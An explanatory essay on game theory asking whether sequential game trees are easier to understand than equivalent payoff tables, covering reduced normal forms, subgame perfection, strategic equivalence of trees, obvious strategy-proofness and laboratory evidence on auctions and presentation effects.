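# Are dynamic games easier to understand than static ones? Game trees, payoff tables and the design of mechanisms people can follow

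## Game trees, payoff tables and what "easier to understand" can mean

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which each person's result depends partly on what other people choose. Examples include chess, poker, auctions, elections and competition between firms. There are two standard ways to write down a game. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when, what each player knows at that point, and the outcome of each path. The normal form is a table that lists every player's complete plans and the outcome of each combination of plans.

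John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, held that a table of complete plans is enough to describe a game, because a player who can think everything through loses nothing by settling on a plan before the first move. Yet people in laboratory experiments often play a game better when they meet it as a sequence of moves than when they have to choose a whole plan at once. This difference matters to the governments and firms that write the rules for auctions, school admissions and the matching of doctors to hospitals, because they can often choose between a one-shot and a step-by-step version of the same rule.

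### From a tree to a table

A game has players, who make the decisions, and outcomes, the ways it can end. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number that is higher the more that player likes the outcome. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Representation of Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, works through a version of matching pennies. Player 1 chooses Head or Tail, and player 2 sees that choice before choosing head or tail. If the two choices match, player 2 gains 1 and player 1 loses 1; if they differ, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1. The game tree has seven positions: the start, two positions at which player 2 moves, and four endings.

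An information set consists of all the positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Player 2 has two information sets here, one after Head and one after Tail, because she can see what player 1 did. If player 1 hid his choice, the tree would look almost the same, but the two positions would form a single information set and she would have to do the same thing at both. The available actions would also have to be the same at both, or she could infer his choice from her options.

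A strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every information set the player has, including those that play may never reach. Player 1 has two plans. Player 2 has two information sets with two actions at each, so she has four plans: to always choose head, to copy player 1, to do the opposite of player 1, and to always choose tail. Each cell of the table lists the payoffs, player 1's first, that result when the players follow one pair of plans down the tree.

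| | Always head | Copy | Do the opposite | Always tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head** | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **Tail** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Any tree converts in this way to exactly one table, apart from the names of the plans, but the same table can fit more than one tree. As MIT OpenCourseWare points out, this table also fits a game in which player 2 picks one of the four plans and player 1 picks Head or Tail without knowing which plan she took. That version of the game is static because each participant submits one complete choice. In a dynamic version, such as the original tree, some participant decides more than once or after seeing something.

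The table can be much larger than the tree. If player 1 chose among ten symbols instead of two, and player 2 still had two replies to each, the tree would have 31 positions. Player 2 would have 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, plans, so the table would have 10,240 cells. *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* (2013) states that, in general, the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the tree. For games with sequential moves and hidden information, *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) describes the table as potentially "dramatically inefficient".

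Some of this bulk is pure duplication. Slantchev (2009), in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example that can be told as a short story. Player 1 first chooses A or B. Choosing A ends the game with 1 for each player. After B, player 2 chooses c, which ends the game with −1 for player 1 and 1 for herself, or d, which gives player 1 another move. He then chooses E, for payoffs of 3 and 2, or F, for payoffs of 4 and 0. Player 1 formally has four plans, AE, AF, BE and BF, but AE and AF cannot lead to different results, because after A the choice between E and F never comes up. The reduced normal form merges plans of one player that lead to the same outcome whatever the others do:

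| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **B, then E** | −1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **B, then F** | −1, 1 | 4, 0 |

Merging shrinks the table when a player's own earlier move rules out one of his later ones. It doesn't shrink the table for the game with ten symbols, because any two of player 2's plans reply differently to some symbol that player 1 might choose. So even the reduced table can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

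### Solving each version

One plan dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do. A dominant strategy is a plan that dominates all of a player's other plans. In the matching game, "copy" is dominant for player 2 because it wins in both rows.

Textbooks distinguish strict from weak dominance, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dominance* illustrates both with a firm and a worker. The firm earns 2 from hiring a worker who works hard, 1 from hiring one who shirks, and 0 if it does not hire. Hiring is strictly dominant because it is better for the firm whatever the worker does. The worker gets 2 for working hard and 3 for shirking if the firm hires, and 0 either way if it does not. Shirking is only weakly dominant because it is never worse and is better if the firm hires. A worker certain that the firm would not hire would have no reason to prefer either plan.

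In most games, not every player has a dominant strategy, so solving the game takes several steps. Iterated elimination of dominated strategies means solving a table by repeatedly deleting plans that another plan dominates. In Slantchev's reduced table, "B, then F" dominates "B, then E" because player 1 gets 4 instead of 3 if player 2 chooses d, and the two plans tie if she chooses c. Once "B, then E" is deleted, c dominates d for player 2. Once d is deleted, player 1 gets 1 from A and −1 from "B, then F", so the remaining plans are A and c.

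Backward induction means solving a tree from its last moves to its first. At the last move, player 1 would pick F, because 4 is more than 3. Player 2, expecting F, would pick c, which gives 1, over d, which gives 0. Player 1, expecting c, picks A, which gives 1, over B, which gives −1. Solving the table takes the same three comparisons in the same order, but the solver has to search for a row or column to delete, whereas in the tree the solver knows to begin at the last move.

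Backward induction assumes a lot about the players. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Backward Induction*, everyone must expect everyone to choose rationally at every later position, even at positions that rational play would never reach. The match between backward induction and elimination also depends on allowing the deletion of plans that sometimes tie with the plan that dominates them. In one exercise in those notes, backward induction picks one plan for each player, while deleting only strictly dominated plans from the table leaves each player with three of four plans.

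### Mechanisms and strategy-proofness

A mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction or an admissions procedure, that turns participants' choices into an outcome. Unlike a game, it does not specify payoffs, because how much a participant likes an outcome depends on preferences that only she knows. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, therefore defines a mechanism as a tree with outcomes, rather than payoffs, at its ends. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, notes that fixing one participant's preferences turns the mechanism into an ordinary game for her.

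In a direct mechanism, each participant reports her preferences once and the organiser computes the outcome. Economists have given direct mechanisms particular attention because of the revelation principle. If each participant in some mechanism has a best way of choosing, given her preferences, then under fairly general conditions a direct mechanism can produce the same outcomes and make an honest report her best choice. This works because the organiser can use her report to make the original choices for her.

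A mechanism is strategy-proof if every participant, whatever her preferences, has a dominant strategy. In a direct mechanism, that strategy is to report her preferences truthfully. She therefore doesn't need to predict or find out what the others will do.

The revelation principle makes a dynamic mechanism and its direct counterpart look interchangeable. Li's survey *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) argues that whether they are depends on what we mean by a mechanism. Early theorists used mechanisms as abstract models of a whole economy, and it did not matter whether people in the economy would recognise them. An auction or an admissions system is an actual set of rules that people have to read and act on, some of them only once in their lives. Telling them that honesty is their best strategy may not be enough, because organisers have been wrong about this. The clearinghouse that matches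 American medical graduates to their first jobs once wrongly assured applicants that its procedure rewarded reporting true preferences. Google made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions. Li thinks both errors were honest, but participants still have reason to distrust such assurances.

### The puzzle

If a dynamic game and a static game have the same payoff table, a fully rational player has the same plans available in each, with the same consequences, and so should play them alike. Theorists dispute, however, whether the table contains everything such a player needs, since trees with the same reduced normal form can have different information sets, as Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) observe in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*.

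In 1990 the economist David Kreps asked whether anyone could find two game trees with the same payoff table that reasonable people would play differently. *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* presents evidence that such trees exist, from three experiments on public goods, shared resources and pure coordination. Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation*, compared small two-player trees with their tables and found systematic differences in what people chose.

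Those experiments show that the format changes play. We can judge more easily whether it improves play when there is a dominant strategy to compare with, and auctions are the best-known case. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step and bidders decide at each price whether to stay or leave, until one remains. If a bidder's plan is just a price at which to leave, the two auctions have the same reduced normal form, and the dominant strategy in both is to go up to one's value for the object and no further.

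Kagel, Harstad and Levin ran ascending clock auctions and sealed-bid auctions in a laboratory in 1987, with 30 rounds for each group. Li reports that the price equaled the second-highest value, as theory predicts, in 76 percent of the clock auctions and at most 20 percent of the sealed-bid ones. Li traces the difference to a property of the clock auction that he calls obvious strategy-proofness.

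The matching game shows a simple reason to expect such an effect. A player 2 who has just seen Head compares two actions in one case, while a player 2 who must pick a column of the table compares four plans across two cases. Zhang states the general version, that at any information set a player need consider only the plans and the hidden moves of others that are consistent with play having reached it. This restriction is visible in the tree but not in the reduced table.

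### Six senses of "easier"

People who call the dynamic version easier to understand can mean quite different things. Five of the six senses below concern the structure of the game, and one concerns how people play it.

- A smaller description: the tree takes less space to write down than the table.
- Guidance on where to start: the order of moves gives the order in which to make the comparisons, the sense that Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, made precise.
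- Fewer cases to imagine: the player needs less contingent reasoning, which means comparing two choices case by case over things she does not know, such as the others' hidden moves.
- Fewer own future moves to plan: the player can see that a move is right without first working out what she will do later.
- A simpler search among one's plans: the player can find the best plan through a series of small comparisons between neighbouring plans, such as one bid and the next bid up, which is Zhang's subject.
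- A higher observed rate of correct play: in an experiment, more participants choose the plan that theory recommends.

Changing a game's format can make it easier to understand in one of these senses and harder in another. Li points out that participants in a dynamic mechanism may not have to imagine the others' hidden moves but may have to plan their own moves far ahead, which they never have to do when they submit a single sealed report.

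## The market entry game: several trees with one payoff table

Much of the dispute over whether the payoff table is enough turns on a game with two firms and two moves. An entrant decides whether to enter a market or stay out. If it stays out, it earns 1 and the incumbent, the firm already in the market, earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, which gives the entrant 2 and the incumbent 1, or fight a price war that leaves both with 0. Each firm decides once and has two plans, so the table has four cells, with the entrant's payoff first:

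| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Enter** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

### The empty threat

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of plans in which no player could gain by changing only their own plan. "Enter, accommodate" is one. "Stay out, fight" is another, because an entrant that expects a price war earns 1 by staying out and 0 by entering, and if the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns 2 whatever it plans.

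In the equilibrium without entry, the incumbent threatens a price war and the entrant believes the threat. The tree makes it easy to see that the threat is empty, because once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 and will take 1. The economist Reinhard Selten drew attention to this problem in 1965. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) explains his insight that two players can each hold an irrational expectation that makes the other look rational. The entrant's fear of a price war makes staying out sensible, and the incumbent's confidence that nobody will enter makes planning a price war harmless.

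Selten's remedy was subgame perfection, which requires the players' plans to form an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single position and can be treated as a game of its own. The incumbent's choice after entry is a subgame, and fighting is not an equilibrium of it.

We can find the same flaw in the table. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 under either strategy. If the entrant enters, the incumbent gets 1 from accommodating and 0 from fighting. Accommodating therefore weakly dominates fighting. Once we delete "fight", the entrant enters, because entering gives it 2 and staying out gives it 1.

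### The argument that the table is enough

In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens renewed von Neumann and Morgenstern's claim that the table contains everything of strategic relevance. Hillas and Kohlberg set out the reasoning. Suppose the incumbent had to settle its plan before the game began. It could already consider anything that would sway it after entry, such as the cost of a price war, and each consideration would affect its incentives in the same way at both times. Its plan for entry only matters if entry happens, so it should choose as if entry had happened. On this view, backward induction is a valid argument about the tree, and a player who has only the table can reach the same conclusions.

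Critics question whether settling a plan in advance really is the same situation, because an incumbent that gives a referee the word "fight" to carry out can't change its mind later, while an incumbent in the original tree can. But if the entrant could see the incumbent's plan, the entrant would have four plans instead of two, and the game would have a different table. If it couldn't, "fight" would still never do better than "accommodate".

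Another argument is that if a method of solving games gives different answers for trees with the same payoff table, at least one answer must depend on how somebody happened to draw the tree.

### Redrawing a tree without changing its table

*Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, F. B. Thompson's 1952 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, identifies four simple transformations of a tree that leave its reduced table unchanged. Together, they can turn any tree into any other with the same reduced table.

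- Interchanging moves: if one player moves after another without knowing what the other did, their moves can swap places.
- Coalescing moves: if a player moves twice in a row and learns nothing in between, the two moves can become one.
- Adding a superfluous move: a player can receive an extra decision that has no effect on the result, at a position she cannot tell apart from one where her decision does matter.
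- Inflation and deflation: information sets that a player can tell apart only by remembering his own earlier move can merge into one, or split again.

The entry game has at least three trees with the same four-cell payoff table. In the original, the incumbent chooses "accommodate" or "fight" only after it has seen the entrant come in. The second tree adds a superfluous move, in which the incumbent makes the same choice after the entrant has stayed out, with no effect on the payoffs. The incumbent cannot tell whether the entrant has come in, so the two firms in effect choose simultaneously. The third tree interchanges their moves, so that the incumbent commits itself in secret before the entrant decides.

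Inflation differs from the other three transformations because it changes what a player remembers. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argue that it also changes the strategic features of the game. They show that inflation is unnecessary for trees with perfect recall, in which players never forget what they once knew or did. Two of the other transformations and a modified version of the third are enough to convert any such finite tree to its reduced table.

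Coalescing can change the set of subgames. One of Hillas and Kohlberg's examples can be read as a more complex entry game. The entrant can stay out, enter with a strong product or enter with a weak one. The incumbent sees whether the entrant has entered, but not with which product, and then resists or yields.

| | Resist | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Enter, strong product** | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
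| **Enter, weak product** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the entrant first decides whether to enter and then picks a product, everything after the decision to enter is a subgame. The strong product is better for the entrant in that subgame whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent should yield, and the entrant should enter and earn 4. If the entrant instead makes a single choice among the three options, the only subgame is the whole game, because the incumbent's two positions belong to one information set. "Stay out, resist" is then subgame perfect. The incumbent can justify resisting by supposing that the entrant, if it did enter, would bring the weak product.

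It seems unreasonable for a firm's prospects to depend on whether it makes one decision or two in immediate succession. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, criticize every known equilibrium refinement defined on the tree for this sensitivity. Iterated elimination in the table gives the same answer for both trees. It removes the weak product first, then "resist", then "stay out".

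### Selten's objection

Selten concluded instead that turning a tree into a table loses information. Hillas and Kohlberg support his view with a game in which elimination makes no progress. Player 1 can end the game at once, with payoffs of 5 for himself and 4 for player 2. If he continues, he chooses up or down while player 2 simultaneously chooses left, centre or right.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
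|---|---|---|---|
| **End the game** | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| **Continue, up** | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| **Continue, down** | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

No plan in this table dominates another. Ending the game is part of an equilibrium, because if player 1 thinks left and centre are equally likely, he expects 4 from up and 3.5 from down, both less than the 5 he gets by ending it. But in the tree, "continue" leads to a subgame whose equilibria are worth 8, 7 or 6 to him, all more than 5, so he should continue.

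In 1975, Selten proposed testing an equilibrium by supposing that every player makes mistakes with some tiny probability. In the simple entry game, if the entrant comes in by mistake with probability ε, accommodating is worth 2 − ε to the incumbent and fighting 2 − 2ε, so the incumbent would not carry out a threat to fight. The test also works on the table above. If player 1 might continue by mistake, player 2 must consider how likely up and down are in that case. Her best choice is left if the probability of up is above 60 percent, centre if it is below 50 percent, and right if it is in between. She never has a reason to mix left and centre, and each of her best choices makes continuing worth at least 6 to player 1.

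In the game with two products, allowing for mistakes over whole plans does not rule out resistance by the incumbent. An entrant who picks rows of the table by accident may pick the weak product more often than the strong one, and then the incumbent is right to resist. Selten therefore used his agent normal form, a table in which a separate agent with the player's payoffs decides at each information set. If entry and product are separate decisions, the agent choosing the product picks the strong one except for rare mistakes, so the incumbent yields. The agent normal form depends on the tree, as Selten wanted.

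Defenders of the table have a strong reply in proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1978. It also allows for mistakes, but requires those that lose a player more to be far rarer than those that lose less. Against an incumbent that resists, the strong product earns 2 and the weak one 1, so choosing the weak product must be the much rarer mistake. The incumbent should then yield, and staying out is no longer best. In 1984 Eric van Damme proved that any proper equilibrium of a table corresponds to a sequential equilibrium in every tree that has that table. Sequential equilibrium is a stricter version of subgame perfection, in which players also act optimally given their beliefs about moves they did not see. The table alone is therefore enough to find an equilibrium consistent with backward induction in all of its trees.

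The agent normal form also has an awkward consequence. Hillas and Kohlberg describe an example by Mertens in which two people who want the same good decision vote on which of them will take it. If each votes for the other, the good decision happens automatically, and if each votes for himself, a coin toss determines who decides. The only equilibrium in undominated plans is for each to vote for himself and then choose correctly. Yet under Selten's test at least one of them must vote for the other, because he guards against his own later mistakes. Under Van Damme's version of the test, players guard only against other people's mistakes.

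### Finding information sets in the table

Mailath and colleagues identified a property, strategic independence, that can be used to find the information sets in a payoff table, which van Damme's theorem on equilibria doesn't do. Suppose we pick some of a player's plans and some of the combinations of plans open to the others. These form an information set of the table if, for any two of the chosen plans, the player also has a chosen plan that gives the same payoffs as the first against those combinations and the same payoffs as the second against all the rest. She can then choose what to do against those combinations without changing the payoffs against the rest.

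In the entry game, the set to test contains both of the incumbent's plans and the entrant's plan to enter. The incumbent needs a plan that gives the same payoffs as "accommodate" if the entrant enters and as "fight" if it stays out. "Accommodate" is such a plan, because the two plans tie in the top row, where the entrant stays out. The tie reflects a decision that the incumbent makes only after seeing entry. If fighting required spare capacity that cost the incumbent 1 in advance, the tie would disappear, and the table would no longer fit a tree in which the incumbent waits to see whether the entrant enters. Mailath and colleagues use sets of this kind to extend subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium to the reduced table.

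Marking the information sets in a payoff table can also let us eliminate more strategies. Schipper (2011) gives an example in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* with two players, Rowena and Colin. Rowena first decides whether Colin will have two options or three when they next choose simultaneously. Colin has six plans, and none of the four that don't use his third option is strictly dominated over the whole table. All four are strictly dominated in the part of the table where he has that option. Similarly, "accommodate" only weakly dominates "fight" over the whole entry table, but strictly dominates it in the row where the entrant enters. Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson proved in 1998 that repeating this kind of deletion, using only information sets found in the table, gives the same result as a demanding form of reasoning about trees.

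Ties in a table can mislead, however, because payoffs may coincide either when two plans lead to the same ending or when two different endings happen to be worth the same. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger remove the second possibility by writing endings instead of payoffs in the cells, and then ask whether every reduced table is the full table of some tree. Slantchev's game in the previous section has the same form as their counterexample. Its reduced table has two columns, three rows and four endings. Since player 2 has only two plans and player 1 only three, each could decide at only one point. If player 1 moved first, two of his three options would have to end the game at once, but only the row for A has the same ending throughout. If player 2 moved first, one of her options would have to end the game, but no column has the same ending throughout. The reduced table is therefore not the full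 table of any tree, and rebuilding the original tree requires a record of which plans the reduction merged.

This problem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A player can choose well from the reduced table without rebuilding the tree, and the full table still has the duplicate rows. But the problem counts against the idea that the reduced table preserves the game's rules as well as its incentives.

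The thesis is harder to defend when players have not thought of all the moves. In another version of Schipper's example, Colin has the third option but is unaware of it, and Rowena can tell him about it. His information set then specifies both what he has seen and which game he believes he is playing. The prediction is that Rowena keeps quiet and uses the option herself, while Colin picks from the two he knows. Schipper can still solve the game with tables, but he needs one for each level of awareness, plus information sets from the tree to specify which table a player has in mind.

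### One transformation matters to a limited player

All these arguments concern players who can reason without limit. Li considers how the transformations affect obvious dominance, which compares the worst result of one plan with the best result of another from the point where the two first diverge. He notes that interchanging or coalescing moves never changes whether a plan is obviously dominant, but adding a superfluous move can.

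In the original tree of the entry game, the incumbent decides after entry, when accommodating is certain to yield 1 and fighting 0, so accommodating is obviously dominant. With the superfluous move, the incumbent decides without knowing whether the entrant is in. Accommodating still yields at least 1, but fighting can now yield 2 if the entrant stays out. Accommodating is therefore still weakly dominant but no longer obviously so, and the incumbent has to consider the two cases separately to see that it is right. The same is true if the incumbent moves first and the entrant cannot see its choice.

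The extra move leaves the players' real choices and plans unchanged, but the incumbent has less information when it chooses. The two trees are therefore different mechanisms for a designer who wants people to recognise their best move, although they are equivalent under Thompson's theorem.

### The size of the table

The entry table is as small as its tree, but this is unusual. In the earlier matching game, each additional symbol that player 1 can choose doubles the number of player 2's plans but adds only three positions to the tree. With thirty symbols, player 2 would have more than a billion plans.

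Computers can get around this by using the sequence form, which Miltersen and Sørensen describe in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel used it to solve games without building the table. The sequence form gives a weight to every sequence of a player's own moves, rather than a probability to every complete plan. The weight is the product of the player's probabilities of making each move in the sequence. At each information set, the weights of the possible next moves must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. A player's expected payoff is then a sum over the endings of the tree, and it is linear in her weights.

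In the version with ten symbols, player 2 has 1,024 plans but only 21 sequences, which are the two replies to each of the ten symbols plus the empty sequence. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the method leads to a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem) whose size is proportional to the size of the tree. Researchers have used it on simplified versions of Texas Hold'em poker with about ten million positions each.

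The empty threat also appears in these calculations. In Miltersen and Sørensen's example, player I can end the game or offer player II $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Standard software found an equilibrium in which player I makes no offer and player II, if asked, would guess that it is the ace, a guess that is right one time in 52. The bad guess does not lower player II's payoff, because player I never makes the offer. Subgame perfection does not exclude this equilibrium, because player II cannot see the card and the tree has no smaller subgame, but dominance does. Miltersen and Sørensen modify the linear programs so that the solution contains no dominated plans and no irrational answers off the expected path.

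It is less clear how much of this applies to people. The exponential count shows that nobody could solve a large game by listing plans and comparing them, but a smaller description isn't necessarily easier to think with. Solving a linear program with 21 weights is no more natural for a person than reading a table. Size also doesn't explain why people bid better in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid one, since both have the same reduced table.

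Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, examines a model of limited reasoning in which the least sophisticated players choose at random and the others respond to what they expect less sophisticated players to do. For games in which everyone sees all earlier moves, the model gives the same prediction for every game with the same full table, but not for games that share only a reduced table. In Slantchev's game, a player who picks at random between A and B ends the game immediately half the time. A random choice among his four full plans gives the same result, because two of them begin with A. The reduced table has three plans, only one of which begins with A, so a random choice ends the game immediately a third of the time. Merging duplicate plans therefore changes the model's prediction, although it makes no difference to a fully rational player. Replacing the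 tree with its full table does not change the prediction, so the model cannot explain any experiment in which people play the tree and the full table differently.

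## Choosing a place and a companion: a tree as instructions for solving a table

Slantchev's game takes the same three comparisons to solve as a table and as a tree, but only the tree shows which comparison comes first. Glazer and Rubinstein proved a general version of this. They begin with two people planning an evening out. Player 1 picks one of two places, T or B, and player 2 picks which of two friends, L or R, will come along. There are four possible evenings:

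| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | a | b |
| **B** | c | d |

The letters stand for outcomes rather than payoffs because the argument has to work for many different tastes. Each player ranks the four evenings without ties, and both know both rankings. Suppose player 1's ranking is b, c, d, a from best to worst, and player 2's is d, c, b, a. Player 1 has no dominant plan, because he prefers B if player 2 chooses L (c over a) and T if player 2 chooses R (b over d). Player 2 prefers R at either place. Someone who starts with the rows can't delete either one, but someone who starts with the columns can delete L, see that player 1 prefers b to d, and arrive at T and R.

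Suppose player 1 moves first and player 2 second. Backward induction starts with player 2, as does solving the table without guesswork. The same tree works for every pair of rankings in which player 2's preference among friends doesn't depend on the place.

### From a guide to a tree

Glazer and Rubinstein call an ordered list of instructions for comparing plans a guide. Each instruction, or round, names a player and a set of that player's plans, but not which plan wins, because that depends on the players' rankings. A plan wins its round if it dominates the others in the set, counting only those plans of the other players that have not already lost. The winner can be compared with other plans in a later round, and the process continues until each player has one plan left. A guide solves a game if every round has a winner. For the evening out, the guide has player 2 compare L with R, and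 then player 1 compare T with B.

Slantchev's reduced table needs three:

1. Player 1 compares "B, then E" with "B, then F".
2. Player 2 compares c with d.
3. Player 1 compares A with the winner of the first comparison.

We build the matching tree by taking the instructions in reverse order. The last instruction becomes the first move, where player 1 chooses between A and a bundle of the two plans that begin with B. Player 2 then chooses c or d without seeing player 1's choice. Finally, if player 1 chose the bundle, he chooses E or F without seeing player 2's choice. Players in such a tree remember their own moves but never see anyone else's.

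Glazer and Rubinstein's Proposition 1 shows that every table and guide have a tree of this kind. The tree is the same for all rankings, and its reduced normal form is the original table. Backward induction solves the tree exactly when the guide solves the table, and the outcome is the same. The proof depends on what the last mover knows. Here player 1 must choose E or F without knowing whether player 2 chose c or d, so he needs an option that is at least as good in both cases. This is the comparison in the guide's first instruction. Replacing his last move with that option leaves a shorter tree, which matches the guide without its first instruction, and the argument repeats.

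If the players can see all earlier moves, backward induction still gives the same outcome whenever the guide solves the game. For Slantchev's game, the resulting tree is his original one plus a few moves that have no effect, such as a choice for player 2 after A.

### What the theorem proves about ease

The tree with hidden moves only gives players an order for solving the table. A player still has to compare her plans against each of the other player's possible moves, as she would in the table. If player 2 could see the place before picking a friend, she would have only one case to think about, but the table would also change. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a tree is easier in one sense, because it shows players where to start, but it does not show that a tree with the same table reduces contingent reasoning.

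Glazer and Rubinstein conclude that the outcome is simpler to calculate from the tree. They don't define a measure of difficulty, show that the tree takes fewer comparisons, or test it on people. The tree saves the solver from searching for the next comparison, which helps more when the table is large. The evening out has only two places to start. If each player had 1,024 plans, there would be more than a million ways per player to pick one plan and check whether another dominates it. A patient solver could recover some of the order from the table, since Mailath and colleagues showed how to find information sets there.

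Players meet the moves of a tree in order, but the guide starts from the last move, so it only helps people who know to read it backward.

### One guide for all preferences

An organiser using such a game as a mechanism usually doesn't know the players' rankings, even if the players know each other's. She has a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible combination of rankings, and she wants a single game that produces the right outcome in every case, which economists call implementing the rule. According to Proposition 2, a table with one fixed guide can implement a rule if and only if a tree in which everyone sees all earlier moves can implement it in subgame-perfect equilibrium. Proposition 1 proves one direction. To prove the other, we write down the tree's reduced table and list the comparisons starting from the end of the tree.

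Having one guide for every case is a real restriction, as an example by Glazer and Motty Perry shows. The players have one of two combinations of rankings, again from best to worst:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Outcome the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case α** | d, b, c, a | b, c, d, a | c |
| **Case β** | b, c, d, a | d, c, b, a | b |

In case β, the evening we already solved, elimination has to start with player 2. In case α, player 1 prefers B whichever friend comes, so we delete T, and player 2 then picks L because she prefers c to d. Starting with player 2 would fail in case α, because she prefers R if player 1 plays T and L if player 1 plays B. The small table implements the rule in both cases, but no single guide solves the table in both.

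No tree with visible moves implements this rule either. Suppose one did. Both players rank a last in both cases, so we can cut off every branch that ends there. Now let player 1 follow his equilibrium plan from case β while player 2 follows hers from case α. In case α, player 1 is departing from equilibrium and must not gain by it. His equilibrium outcome, c, is the worst one left for him, so play must end at c. But in case β, player 2 is the one departing, and her equilibrium outcome, b, is the worst one left for her, so the same play must also end at b, which is a contradiction.

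If the players work out the order of elimination for themselves, the table can therefore implement this rule, but the tree can't. An organiser who wants the format to supply the order has to give up the rule. How much sequential moves expand or restrict the set of rules that can be implemented depends on the theory of how people play. Sequential and simultaneous games can implement exactly the same rules under some solution concepts, which Xiong (2024) calls additive in *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, but whether a rule can be made obviously strategy-proof can depend on the format.

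### Drawing the tree without changing the moves

Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, gave people the same games as tables and as trees. Their simplest game resembles the market entry game. Player 1 can choose L, which gives both players 4, or R, which lets player 2 decide the result. If she then chooses l, the payoffs are 0 for him and 1 for her, and if she chooses r, they are 6 and 3. In a third format, people looked at the tree but chose simultaneously. Wang (2025), in *Dominance-Solvable Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives the results:

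| | Table | Tree, played in sequence | Tree, played simultaneously |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chose R** | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| **Player 2 chose r** | 80% | 98% | 88% |

When the game was shown as a table, player 2 chose r 80 percent of the time, so R was worth an average of 4.8 to player 1, compared with 4 for L. Most people playing as player 1 still chose L. Schotter and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to use and to fear empty threats when a game looks like a single simultaneous choice.

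The third format separates the effect of the drawing from the effect of the information. Player 2 saw a tree but knew no more than she did with the table, yet player 1 chose R almost as often as when the moves were actually sequential. This is good evidence that the tree serves as a guide, at least for the player who has to predict the other. Player 2 also did better with the tree than with the table, and better still when she could see player 1's move.

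The size of the effect doesn't fit the idea as well. A guide should save the most effort in complicated games, and Schotter and colleagues were surprised to find the strongest presentation effects in the simplest ones. Wang's slides include one of their harder games:

| | m | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **M** | 6, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 6 | 0, 1 |

T dominates B for player 1. Once B is eliminated, m dominates t and b for player 2, so player 1 should choose M. In the table, player 1 chose M only 16 percent of the time and player 2 chose m only 26 percent of the time. In the tree, player 1 either took T or went on. Player 2 could then end the game with t, and otherwise the two chose simultaneously, player 1 between M and B and player 2 between m and b. The tree helped little, and player 1 still took T 70 percent of the time. Every player 1 who went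 on chose M, but player 2 chose b 69 percent of the time, which left both players with nothing.

Glazer and Rubinstein's construction would produce a different tree. Player 1 would first choose between M and a bundle of T and B, player 2 would choose next without seeing his move, and player 1 would choose between T and B last if he had taken the bundle. Working backward, each step would then have a clearly best option. The tree in the experiment ends with a simultaneous choice in which neither player has a dominant option. To solve it, player 2 has to reason that someone who gave up a sure 4 can't be aiming for 3. Both trees have the same reduced table, but only Glazer and Rubinstein's contains the order of elimination.

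### Letting the other player choose

Cooper and Van Huyck offer another explanation of why people chose differently in their small trees, where the second mover sees the first move, than in the equivalent tables. People who played the tree were consistently more likely to let the other player make a choice that mattered. Differences in people's ability to do backward induction, in their concern for each other's payoffs or in the cost of a mistake did not account for the results.

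In the simplest game of Schotter and colleagues, R is both the correct move and the one that lets player 2 choose, so either explanation fits the rise from 43 to 92 percent. Slantchev's game would distinguish the two explanations, because by backward induction player 1 should end it at once, while a preference for letting the other person choose would lead him toward B, where he can expect to lose. If Cooper and Van Huyck are right, a tree could lead people away from the theoretical solution in such games.

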